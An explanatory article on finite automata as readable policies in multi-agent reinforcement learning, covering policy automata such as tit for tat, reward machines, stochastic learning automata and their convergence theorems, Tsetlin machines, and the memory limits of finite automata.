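# Automata as interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

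## Policies, automata and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number (the reward) along with the next state. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the reward added up over time. A policy may fix one action for each state or assign a probability to every action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). For a small problem, a table can list these actions or probabilities for every state. Large problems have too many states for a table, so researchers usually use a neural network instead. They can still run the network to see what the agent does in a given state, but they can no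 longer read the policy as they could in a table.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in one environment, where each agent's best action depends on what the others do. One example is the grid world in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026), where three agents move among coloured walls. Pressing a coloured button lowers the walls of that colour, but the red button works only when agents 2 and 3 press it together. The team succeeds when agent 1 reaches a goal square. Waiting on the red button is a good policy for agent 2 only if agent 3 has learned to come. Since agent 3 is still learning, the right policy for agent 2 keeps changing during training, a problem known as non-stationarity.

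Agents also seldom observe the full state, a condition called partial observability. In the grid world, agent 1 can detect presses of the yellow and red buttons but not of the green one. Quite different states can produce the same observation, so an agent has to use memory to help distinguish them. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an agent's local policy as a mapping from its own past actions and observations to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. The number of possible histories grows quickly. If two players each choose between two moves, there are four possible outcomes in one round and $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible histories after five, and a complete strategy has to specify what to do after each of them.

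Recurrent neural networks cope by compressing the history. The network keeps a hidden state $h$, a list of numbers, and at each step computes a new one from the old one and the latest observation $o$. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write this as

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, h_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action. Every weight in $f$ and $\pi$ is open to inspection. The trouble, according to Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, lies in the memory itself, a long vector of continuous numbers that complex gating networks update. A value of 0.37 in the fifth place has no name, and nothing marks the point at which a slightly different value would amount to a different memory.

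Researchers disagree about what such a vector holds. The standard interpretation is that it holds a belief, a probability estimate over the states the agent cannot see. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) proposes that it holds only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. In the paper's experiment, however, training on reward alone mostly failed to produce the extra structure this account predicts. Li and colleagues report results more encouraging for replacing the vector with a few discrete states. In mazes and video games, once their trained policies had adapted to a task, the hidden states settled into closed loops and returned to the loop after a disturbance. A loop is still continuous, though, so turning it into discrete states requires choosing where to divide it.

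### The policy automaton

A policy automaton does the job of the recurrent network with a memory that can take only finitely many values. It consists of:

- a finite set of internal states $Q$, which are the things the agent can remember (as opposed to the states of the environment);
- a start state $q_0$;
- a finite set of inputs $X$;
- a transition function $\delta: Q \times X \to Q$, which gives the next internal state;
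- an action function $\lambda$, which gives the action.

In a Moore machine, the action depends only on the internal state, so $\lambda: Q \to A$, where $A$ is the set of actions. In a Mealy machine, it also depends on the current input, so $\lambda: Q \times X \to A$. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses Mealy machines because they need fewer states. Its controllers can also randomise over actions and transitions.

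An automaton's input set must be finite, so a discretiser first converts raw observations, such as camera images or joint angles, into a limited set of symbols. In Koul and colleagues' work, the discretiser is itself a neural network. The automaton cannot react to any information the discretiser discards, and if the symbols are unlabelled codes, readers cannot tell from the automaton's diagram which observations trigger each transition.

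Finite memory also has a computational advantage. Given a model of the environment, Hudák and colleagues pair each environment state with each memory state of the controller. This gives a Markov chain (a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities), and they can compute its expected reward exactly. They have to estimate the recurrent network's expected reward by simulation.

### Tit for tat by hand

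The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

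*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) writes tit for tat as a Moore machine with two states, $q_C$ and $q_D$, starting in $q_C$. The paper's payoffs differ from those above, but this does not affect the machine. The action function is $\lambda(q_C) = C$ and $\lambda(q_D) = D$. The input is the opponent's move. From either state, C leads to $q_C$ and D leads to $q_D$. The machine therefore sorts the 1,024 histories into two groups based only on the opponent's last move.

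Here is the machine against an opponent who follows the script C, D, D, C, C:

| Round | State | Tit for tat | Opponent | Payoff to tit for tat | Payoff to opponent | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $q_C$ | C | C | 3 | 3 | $q_C$ |
| 2 | $q_C$ | C | D | 0 | 5 | $q_D$ |
| 3 | $q_D$ | D | D | 1 | 1 | $q_D$ |
| 4 | $q_D$ | D | C | 5 | 0 | $q_C$ |
| 5 | $q_C$ | C | C | 3 | 3 | $q_C$ |

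Both players finish with 12 points. A Mealy machine would need only one state if it received a special input for the first move, because it can choose each later action directly from the opponent's last move.

The diagram also contains something that a record of play may lack. Two tit-for-tat players who meet each other cooperate forever and never enter $q_D$, so an onlooker sees nothing but cooperation and cannot tell them from players who would put up with anything. The threat is nevertheless there in the machine for anyone to read. (Rubinstein observes that players who had to pay for each state would have reason to drop the unused one.)

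Tit for tat is a convenient example because it is tiny, but it is not the best strategy known. Knight's *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes the largest tournament of the game so far, drawn from a library of more than 250 strategies. Tit for tat did not win, and the top performer from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Trained machines tend to be bigger. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) shows machines with sixteen states, two of which go unused in the trained machines. They act on the current state and the opponent's last move. A reader can trace such a machine by hand, but it has up to 32 transitions, and it is far from obvious that any short sentence sums them up. Wolfram's *Games between Programs* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. In his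 minimal models of evolution and machine learning, programs that evolve towards a simple goal usually behave in complicated ways.

### Learning automata and reward machines

Two other things in this literature go by the name of automaton, and neither is a policy automaton.

A stochastic learning automaton is a method of learning. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, introduce it through a student who must choose among several answers to a question and an unreliable teacher. The teacher may say "wrong" to any answer, even the correct one, but says it least often to the correct one. The student begins with equal probabilities, picks an answer at random, hears the teacher's response, adjusts the probabilities and picks again. The learner's "states" are its actions, and it ends with a probability for each. Narendra and Thathachar saw the risk of confusion and conceded that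 the deterministic automata of the Soviet mathematician Michael Tsetlin had a claim to the same name. The term is still used in their sense, for instance in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025).

A reward machine is an automaton that describes the task. In the running example of *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The agent earns no reward while the machine is in its initial state. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to a second state, where reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward. A labelling function, which serves as the discretiser, detects the events "coffee", "office" and "decoration", and the machine turns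 the sequence of events into rewards.

The policy is separate from the machine. It takes the agent's position and the machine's current state and returns a move, and Toro Icarte and colleagues train it with standard methods, including deep neural networks. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also describes an agent that tracks the machine's state alongside the environment's and learns with ordinary algorithms. For teams, Varricchione and colleagues split the machine for the whole task into one per agent, each covering only the events its agent can observe. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assign task automata at run time ("reach token 6 and then 8") and feed numerical encodings of all the team's tasks to every agent's neural policy.

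Reward machines partly explain an agent's behavior. They show the order of the subgoals and store part of the agent's memory in readable form. In the coffee task, for example, the machine's state shows whether the agent is carrying coffee. But the network determines the agent's route and what it does when another agent blocks the corridor, and the reward machine doesn't explain those choices. A reward machine also records what the designer rewards, and the agent may have learned to do something else. Whether automata make agents easier to explain is therefore mainly a question about policy automata.

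### Automata that act and automata fitted afterwards

Some agents use an automaton as their policy from the start, while in other cases researchers train a neural policy and then fit an automaton to its behaviour. Surveys call an explanation intrinsic when the policy itself is readable and post-hoc when it comes from a second model made after training. Saulières counts 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one. He lists Koul and colleagues' state machines under graphs, which account for only 5 of the 54 works and 9 of the 34. Decision trees are more common in both groups.

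If the automaton is itself the policy, a reader who traces it correctly will know the agent's next move, or the probability of each move if the automaton randomises. An automaton fitted to imitate another policy can mislead even a careful reader. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the explanation is then the approximating model, not the original policy, and that a model trained to imitate an agent has learned only from the situations in its examples. This limitation is more serious with several agents, because a new partner or opponent brings new situations.

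An automaton can also move from one group to the other. Hudák and colleagues train a recurrent network, fit a controller to it and then evaluate the controller by itself. If engineers deploy the controller instead of the network, any mismatch between the two matters only if it affects reward.

### Four yardsticks

Reward and fidelity are easy to confuse, but they should be measured separately because one model of a policy can earn more than another yet be less faithful to it. In the five rounds above, tit for tat earned 12 points against the scripted opponent. As a model of tit for tat, "always cooperate" would earn 9 points and make the same move in three of the five rounds. "Always defect" would earn 17, because the scripted opponent does not retaliate, but it would match tit for tat in only two rounds.

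Fidelity is how closely the readable model reproduces the agent's choices. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it as the percentage of states in which the readable policy and the original choose the same action. The score depends on which states come up. Against an opponent who never defects, "always cooperate" agrees with tit for tat every time, even though tit for tat would retaliate against a defection. *ReShap* (2026) reports action agreement to complement its comparison of returns. For agents trained with one of its three algorithms, the recorded play in each of two Atari games contained only one distinct action, so a model that always chose that action would have scored 100 per cent. In MARL the other agents help determine which states arise, so a fidelity score is specific to the partners and opponents it was measured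 with.

Readability is usually measured by size. Rubinstein counted states, but called the measure naive because it leaves out how complicated the transitions are. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, find no agreed measure of interpretability and object to counting the nodes of a decision tree, since a reader follows only one path through the tree to work out an action. They separately estimate the effort of working out a single action, using the policy's running time, and the effort of reading the entire policy, using its length in bytes. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code. For automata, the two kinds of effort differ sharply, because working out one step takes a single lookup in the transition table however large the machine is, while understanding the strategy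 may require reading every state.

The remaining measure is whether people who see the model can predict what the agent will do, or question it correctly, for example by noticing a mistaken move. The SILVER study asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to infer which action a decision tree would choose in the game Ms. Pac-Man, and recorded their accuracy and response time. Because they were predicting the tree rather than the neural policy behind it, their accuracy shows how well they could predict the agent only to the extent that the tree matches that policy. For teams of agents, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that explanations improved users' performance and their opinion of the explanations, without slowing them down. Performance and opinion need to be measured separately because, as Milani and colleagues warn, a plausible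 but invalid account of an agent's behaviour may raise people's trust in the agent without giving them grounds for it.

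## Stochastic learning automata: what is proved about them in games

The policy of a stochastic learning automaton with two actions is a single number, the probability of choosing the first. These learners are also simple enough that mathematicians can often prove where a group of them will end up, which is rare in multi-agent learning. *Learning Automata as a Basis for Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Nowé, Verbeeck and Peeters) recommends them as a foundation for MARL partly for this reason. Each learner needs to know only its own rewards, not the others' strategies.

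### From rows of states to probabilities

Mathematical psychologists first used stochastic learning automata to model observed behaviour, and Tsetlin's group studied them in the 1960s as models of adaptation. Narendra and Thathachar brought them into electrical engineering in the 1970s.

Tsetlin's automaton, an ancestor of the learners that Narendra and Thathachar surveyed, is a true finite-state machine. For two actions it has $2N$ states in a row, and it takes one action in the left half and the other in the right. A reward moves it one step deeper into its current half, and a failure moves it one step towards the other half. With $N = 3$, an automaton at the far end of its half switches actions after three failures in a row. In a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, its performance approaches the optimum as $N$ grows.

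The later learners replace the row of states with a list of probabilities, one per action. The most studied update rule is linear reward-inaction. If the learner takes action $i$ and receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, then

$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + a\,r\,(1-p_i), \qquad p_j \leftarrow p_j - a\,r\,p_j \quad \text{for every other action } j,$$

where $a$ is the step size. Take $a = 0.1$ and a learner at $(0.5, 0.5)$. A reward of 1 for the first action moves it to $(0.55, 0.45)$, and a second such reward to $(0.595, 0.405)$. A reward of 0 changes nothing, hence "inaction". The rule makes no comparison between actions. Even a mediocre action gains probability whenever it pays something, and a better one overtakes it only by gaining faster.

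Linear reward-penalty also updates the probabilities after a failure. When the reward is 0, the chosen action loses a fraction $a$ of its probability and the other actions gain what it lost, so with $a = 0.1$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ becomes $(0.45, 0.55)$ if the first action was chosen. *Game Theory and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Nowé, Vrancx and De Hauwere, 2012) also describes reward-ε-penalty, a compromise that uses a much smaller step for failures than for successes.

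The two main rules, reward-penalty and reward-inaction, produce quite different policies. Suppose three actions fail 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the time, whatever the other agents do. Armstrong (2026), in *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal*, calculates that reward-penalty settles on average at probabilities of 0.652, 0.217 and 0.130. These are inversely proportional to the failure rates, so a reader can tell from the policy that the second action fails three times as often as the first. Reward-inaction instead moves towards certainty on one action, usually the best if the steps are small. Its final policy shows only which action it settled on, but if that action is the best one, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, against about 80 per cent for the reward-penalty mixture.

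### Two learners in a coordination game

Nowé, Vrancx and De Hauwere give a game in which two players each choose between two actions, here A and B. If both choose A, each gets 5. If both choose B, each gets 10. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Dividing by 10 puts the rewards on the scale the update rule needs. Here are five possible rounds for two reward-inaction learners with $a = 0.1$, each starting at 0.5:

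| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Reward to each | Each learner's probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 2 | A | B | 0 | 0.475 |
| 3 | B | B | 1 | 0.528 |
| 4 | B | A | 0 | 0.528 |
| 5 | B | B | 1 | 0.575 |

One column is enough for both learners because their probabilities start equal and change only when they choose the same action, which earns both the same reward. Neither learner sees what the other did. Under reward-penalty, their probabilities would diverge. Round 1 would leave both at 0.5, since half a reward and half a penalty cancel out at that value, but the mismatch in round 2 would move their probabilities of B to 0.55 and 0.45.

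The table records one lucky or unlucky sequence. To see where the learners tend to go, consider the average change in one step. Write $E_i$ for the expected reward of action $i$ against the other player's current policy. With probability $p_i$ the learner picks $i$ and its probability rises by $aE_i(1-p_i)$ on average. With probability $p_j$ it picks some other action $j$, and $p_i$ falls by $aE_jp_i$. Adding these up gives

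$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p_i] = a\,p_i\Big(E_i - \sum_j p_j E_j\Big).$$

An action gains probability if it yields a higher reward than the learner's current average, and loses probability if it yields a lower one. Biologists use the same equation, called the replicator equation, to describe a population in which types with above-average fitness spread. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model from 1950s psychology converges to this equation in a continuous-time limit, as the learning steps become ever smaller. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, explain that this model amounts to reward-inaction. They also simulated pairs of learners in three games with a step of 0.001, and the learners' paths followed the equation closely.

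For the coordination game, let $x$ and $y$ be the two learners' probabilities of B. The average change in $x$ is $a\,x(1-x)(1.5y - 0.5)$, which is positive whenever $y$ exceeds one third. Two learners that both start above one third tend towards B, the better outcome, and two that start below it tend towards A. Learners that start at 0.5 are more likely to end up at B, but eight early matches on A with no match on B would bring both below one third, and they would then tend towards A. Someone who knows the payoffs can work this out by hand before the learners play, which nobody could do for two recurrent neural networks.

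When steps are not tiny, the replicator equation is only a guide. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three models, one each from biology, imitation and online learning. All three approach the replicator equation as steps shrink, but with finite steps they can behave drastically differently, even in symmetric two-player, two-action games. Learning automata are not among the three, but the same caution applies to using their average path to predict an actual run.

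### What the convergence theorems cover

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. It is strict if any such change would make the player worse off. In 1994 P. S. Sastry, V. V. Phansalkar and M. A. L. Thathachar studied reward-inaction learners in games with any number of players and no special relation between their payoffs. They approximated the learning process by differential equations, which requires small steps. Nowé and colleagues summarise what they found:

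- Every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point, meaning that the average change there is zero.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable, so learners that start close enough to it approach it.
- Every stationary point that is not a Nash equilibrium is unstable.

These local results describe what happens near a given point, and do not guarantee that learners will reach an equilibrium from every starting point. In the coordination game, "both always A" and "both always B" are strict equilibria and attract nearby learners. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses B with probability one third, and learners that move slightly away from it tend to move further away.

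*Absolutely expedient algorithms for learning Nash equilibria* (Phansalkar, Sastry and Thathachar, 1994) extends the analysis to the wider class of rules that raise the learner's expected reward at every step in a fixed environment. The players do not know the payoff distributions or each other's moves. Every stable stationary point is again a Nash equilibrium, and the learners always converge to an equilibrium if the game meets further conditions. Games in which all players receive the same payoff are among the easier cases. For these games, Nowé and colleagues report convergence to a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises.

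Learners can still settle on an unstable outcome. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, by Georgios Chasparis, points out that convergence to outcomes that are not Nash equilibria cannot be ruled out when the step size is constant. For example, dividing the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 5 makes mutual cooperation pay 0.6. If two reward-inaction learners have both reached a 99 per cent probability of cooperating, the average change is towards mutual defection, the only equilibrium. But with $a = 0.1$, each round of mutual cooperation cuts each player's probability of defecting by 6 per cent. That probability shrinks so quickly that the chance that neither player ever defects again is about 72 per cent. With $a = 0.01$ it is under 4 per cent. Smaller steps make the theorem a better guide but slow down learning.

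(The players in this example are better off for missing the equilibrium. The theorems concern stability, not payoffs.)

Chasparis has each learner choose at random with a small probability $\lambda$, so that it never stops trying alternatives. A sufficiently small $\lambda$ excludes the false resting points. In coordination games of any size, the pure Nash equilibria are then stochastically stable. Roughly, this means that as $\lambda$ shrinks, the learners spend almost all their time near these equilibria in the long run. The 2025 paper adds an aspiration level, a slowly updated average of the learner's own rewards. If a reward falls short of this level, the action gains less probability. In one setting of the rule, a reward of 0.5 against an aspiration of 0.9 counts as only 0.1. The aspiration level also shows a reader what rewards the learner has been getting.

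Other games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability. Bloembergen and colleagues show that the average path of reward-inaction circles this point without approaching it. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (2022) changes the rule so that probabilities move towards limits slightly inside 0 and 1, such as an upper limit of 0.999. The modified rule can reach equilibria in which players randomise. A mixture that remains after learning may therefore be an equilibrium, as in matching pennies, rather than indecision.

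### One automaton for each situation

The games so far repeat the same situation. Most multi-agent problems have many situations, or states. Researchers model these problems as Markov games, in which both the rewards and the next state depend on the current state and all the agents' actions.

To handle several states, an agent can use a separate learning automaton for each one. For a decision problem with one agent, *Decentralized learning in finite Markov chains* (1986) proved that these automata together converge to the policy with the highest long-run reward per step, provided the updates are small enough. In 2008, Peter Vrancx, Katja Verbeeck and Ann Nowé extended this approach to Markov games, with one automaton per agent per state.

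In their algorithm, which Nowé and colleagues set out in full, only the current state's automata are active, and each picks an action for its agent. These automata update only when play next returns to that state. Each agent then adds the reward it has collected and the number of steps that have passed since its last visit to running totals for the action it took there. Total reward divided by total steps estimates the average reward per step that follows from that action, and the automaton uses this estimate as $r$ in the reward-inaction rule. For example, if an action has so far led to 12 units of reward over 20 steps, then $r = 0.6$, and with $a = 0.1$ the action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.53.

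One can analyse this by treating every automaton as a player in one large repeated game, so two agents and ten states make a game of twenty players. The learners converge to a pure equilibrium of the large game if it has one, and this corresponds to a pure equilibrium between the agents' policies. The proof also assumes ergodicity, meaning that play keeps returning to every state whichever fixed policies the agents follow. A task with a dead end violates this assumption unless someone resets it.

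The other condition is that a pure equilibrium exists, but Nowé and colleagues note that some Markov games have equilibria only in randomised policies. When agents care about average reward, there may be no equilibrium at all in policies that depend only on the current state, and players may have to condition on the history of play. *Decentralized Learning in General-sum Markov Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry, 2024) describes provable convergence as still challenging outside zero-sum games and potential games, where a single function tracks every player's incentives. The paper's own method aims for approximate equilibria.

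The learning path is also harder to draw. *Switching Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Vrancx, Tuyls and colleagues, 2008) uses piecewise replicator dynamics, in which learning follows different replicator equations in different regions. The paper illustrates the method with two agents and two states, and it's not obvious that a person could follow the picture with many more agents or states.

### Learning without seeing the reward

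All these learners receive a reward signal directly. Armstrong (2026) studies a hierarchy in which only the top level does. In the paper's example, a platform sends each request to one of several providers of AI models, the provider passes it to a model, and the model's operator picks a configuration. The platform scores the result but keeps the score private, so a provider can observe only whether its share of the platform's requests has risen or fallen.

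A provider that handles a request can infer whether it succeeded from the change in its own share. Suppose the platform splits requests equally between two providers, and provider 1 splits its own equally between models a and b. The platform and the providers all use reward-penalty with a step of 0.1. In the first round, provider 1 picks model a and the request succeeds, so the platform raises provider 1's share from 0.5 to 0.55. Provider 1 infers success from the rise and increases model a's probability from 0.5 to 0.55. In the second round, provider 1 picks model b and the request fails. Its share drops to 0.495, so it infers failure and cuts model b's probability from 0.45 to 0.405. Provider 2 was idle in both rounds and must ignore the changes in its own share, which fell when provider 1 succeeded and rose when provider 1 failed.

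Armstrong proves that this inference is exact at every depth for any rule under which success always raises the chosen action's probability and failure never does. Under reward-inaction, a failure leaves the share unchanged, and the provider treats no change as failure. The hierarchy therefore behaves the same in every round as one in which every level receives the score, so existing convergence proofs for hierarchies under these rules still apply. In simulations with up to 16,384 endpoints and 300-digit arithmetic, all 4.15 million inferred signals were correct. In an earlier version that used ordinary computer arithmetic, rounding made 0.8 per cent of them wrong.

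In a separate experiment, Armstrong repeatedly moved the best of 27 endpoints to another branch of the tree. Plain reward-inaction stayed on its old path after each move and averaged a 63 per cent success rate. When every action kept a minimum probability of 0.01, the average rose to 88 per cent, the highest of any rule in the comparison. A policy that chooses one action with certainty is easy to read but slow to change, which is a problem if other agents are still learning.

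However, the setting is narrower than a game. Each round activates a single path through the tree, so siblings never act at the same time, and the method cannot divide credit among agents that jointly produced a result. A provider must also know for certain whether its share rose or fell, which it could not reliably infer from a noisy count of incoming requests. Armstrong proposes a new update rule that keeps requests spread over several good options, but it remains an open question whether a whole hierarchy converges under this rule when every level is learning.

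### How much the probabilities explain

The list of probabilities is the learner's policy itself, so it fully describes what the learner will do and there is no question of fidelity. An analyst who knows the payoffs can also explain how the learners got there. The pair settled on B because both started above one third and chance did not divert them. Saulières's survey sorts readable policies into hierarchies, rules, trees, graphs, equations and programs. It has no category for learning automata, although they seem to qualify by this standard.

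The list does not show why a learner chooses an action. A learner may pick B 98 per cent of the time because its partner picks B, or because B brings a high reward whatever the partner does, and the numbers are the same in both cases. The numbers also record little of the past. In the coordination example, the learners stood at 0.475 after both the first and second rounds, so nobody could tell from the policy that they had just failed to match.

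More seriously, the basic learner cannot respond to particular moves. Once learning stops, it is in effect a one-state policy automaton that draws its action from fixed probabilities, so it cannot play tit for tat. One could give each possible last move its own automaton, but this starts to build a table of histories.

Tables grow quickly. On a grid of 25 cells, an agent that considers only its own position needs 25 lists of probabilities. If its choice depends on the positions of three agents, it needs up to $25^3 = 15{,}625$. As with a large policy automaton, a reader can still look up any single entry but is unlikely to understand the whole. Nowé and colleagues describe a way to limit the growth, though for a different kind of learner. They give the example of automated warehouse vehicles that have to consider each other only when they are close. An agent first learns alone, then uses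 a statistical test to find the states in which other agents change its rewards, and expands the table only for those states. A reader could also see from such a table where the other agents matter.

### Logical clauses from Tsetlin's automata

Tsetlin machines, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, use the same simple units to build logical rules that can serve as reasons for an output. Each unit is a small automaton with Tsetlin's row of states, and its two actions are to include one condition in a rule or exclude it. The included conditions, joined by "and", form a clause, and many clauses vote on the output. For agent 2 in the grid world described earlier, a clause might be "if the red wall is up and agent 3 is at the red button, press". A reader can check that clause against the situation, which is impossible with a bare probability of 0.98.

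The standard Tsetlin machine, however, learns from labelled examples, while a reinforcement learner has only rewards. To produce a policy, the machine needs labels from another source, such as the actions of an agent it imitates or estimates of the reward each action will bring. If it imitates an agent, its clauses describe a copy, which again may not match the original. Even if each clause makes sense by itself, a vote among hundreds of them may be no easier to follow than a large table.

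## What finite automata can and cannot express

A learner whose final policy is a fixed list of probabilities cannot play tit for tat, but a machine with two states can. More states allow more elaborate responses to the past, but there are some strategies that no finite automaton can play, however many states it has.

### A strategy that needs unlimited memory

Suppose that a Moore machine with $n$ states could play the strategy "defect exactly when the opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated" in a game with no last round. The opponent can open with any number of defections from 0 to $n$. There are $n+1$ such openings but only $n$ states, so two of the openings, with $i$ and $j$ defections where $i < j$, must leave the machine in the same state.

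If the opponent now cooperates $i$ times, the two counts are equal after the shorter opening, so the machine should cooperate. After the longer one, defections lead by $j - i$, so it should defect. But the machine started from the same state in both cases and has received the same inputs since, so it must make the same move in both, which is wrong in one of them. The argument works for any $n$. Mealy machines have the same limitation, because one can rewrite any Mealy machine as a larger Moore machine.

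The general test behind this argument is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, states for machines that accept or reject strings. Two histories belong to the same class if every continuation produces the same output after either one. A finite automaton exists exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest one has one state per class. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2018), in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games*, use the same idea to build strategy automata for repeated games. Tit for tat has two classes, while the counting strategy has infinitely many, one for each possible lead of defections over cooperations.

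The counting strategy can be the best policy under partial observability. Suppose an agent meets a stranger who is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. A friendly stranger cooperates in 60 per cent of rounds and a hostile one in 40 per cent, at random and regardless of what the agent does. The agent earns 1 in each round in which it cooperates with a friendly stranger or defects against a hostile one, but it never sees these rewards. The odds that the stranger is friendly are 1.5 raised to the power of the stranger's cooperations minus its defections. The agent should therefore defect when the stranger has defected more often than it has cooperated, cooperate when it has defected less often, and do either when the counts are equal. Optimal play requires unbounded memory even with this freedom, because the proof still works if one compares openings whose lengths differ by at least two.

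A finite automaton can still play near-optimally. A counter that stops at a lead of 10 in either direction has 21 states, and in the long run it chooses correctly in about 98.6 per cent of rounds. Ehud Kalai and William Stanford proved a more general result in 1988, which Burkov and Chaib-draa restate, for repeated games in which later rewards count for less. It applies to subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy after any history, including histories that should never arise. For any such equilibrium and any margin of error, some finite automaton gives every player nearly the same payoff as the equilibrium, and nobody can gain more than the margin by deviating from it. Discounting makes this plausible, because if each round counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before, everything after round 200 carries about 0.0035 per cent of the total weight.

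A fixed number of rounds removes the problem because it bounds the lead. In a 200-round match, the lead lies between −200 and 200, so 401 states are enough, one for each value. Each defection moves the machine up one state, each cooperation moves it down one, and the machine defects in the 200 states above zero. (Even 201 states would do, because a lead of 100 in either direction cannot disappear before the last decision.) One sentence can describe this 401-state machine, so the number of states can greatly overstate how hard a machine is to understand.

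A finite automaton can also represent any other strategy for a match of fixed length, if necessary by using a separate state for every history. *Computer Science and Game Theory* counts $2^n - 1$ histories at which a player must choose in an $n$-round match, and $2^{2^n-1}$ strategies. A five-round match has about 2.1 billion strategies. For 200 rounds, an automaton with one state per history would need about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ states.

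### Where the states come from

Neural networks on real computers have finite memory too. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network whose hidden state consists of $D$ numbers with $k$ bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states, so it cannot play the counting strategy forever either. A designer who chooses an automaton often gives up compactness. A network can store a lead between −200 and 200 in nine bits, since $2^9 = 512$, while the automaton needs a separate state for every value. If the network's hidden state has 64 numbers of 32 bits each, the equivalent automaton has up to $2^{2048}$ states, a number with 617 digits. A trained network may use very few of these states, and extraction relies on that.

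The gap can be even wider for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin study a simplified transformer that accepts or rejects strings and in which each position attends to exactly one other. They construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a parameter $n$, but whose shortest accepted string has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. The shortest string an automaton accepts is no longer than its number of states, so an automaton needs roughly $2^{2^n}$ states to match such a transformer, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for $n = 6$. Yet no transformer in this class can tell whether a string of identical symbols has even length, which an automaton can do with two states. The compact transformers were constructed for a proof, and evidence is mixed on whether training can find similar ones.

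A more common reason for an automaton to need many states is that it has to remember recent moves. For two players with two actions each, remembering the last $k$ joint moves takes up to $4^k$ states, which is 64 for three rounds and 1,048,576 for ten. *Limits of correlation* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) names this kind of limited memory, called bounded recall, and finite automata as the two most common models of bounded complexity in repeated games. Automata are more compact when an old event matters. Two states are enough to record whether the opponent has ever defected, which no fixed-length record of the opponent's recent moves can do.

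Adding agents multiplies the states again. When deterministic automata play each other, what happens next depends on their joint state, the combination of states they are in. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, point out that two such machines have finitely many joint states, so their play must eventually repeat. Five agents with ten states each have only 50 states if a reader studies each machine separately, but $10^5 = 100{,}000$ joint states. If the agents also move on a grid of 25 cells and may share cells, there are $25^5 \times 10^5$ combinations of positions and states, nearly a trillion. Many will never occur, but identifying them requires further analysis.

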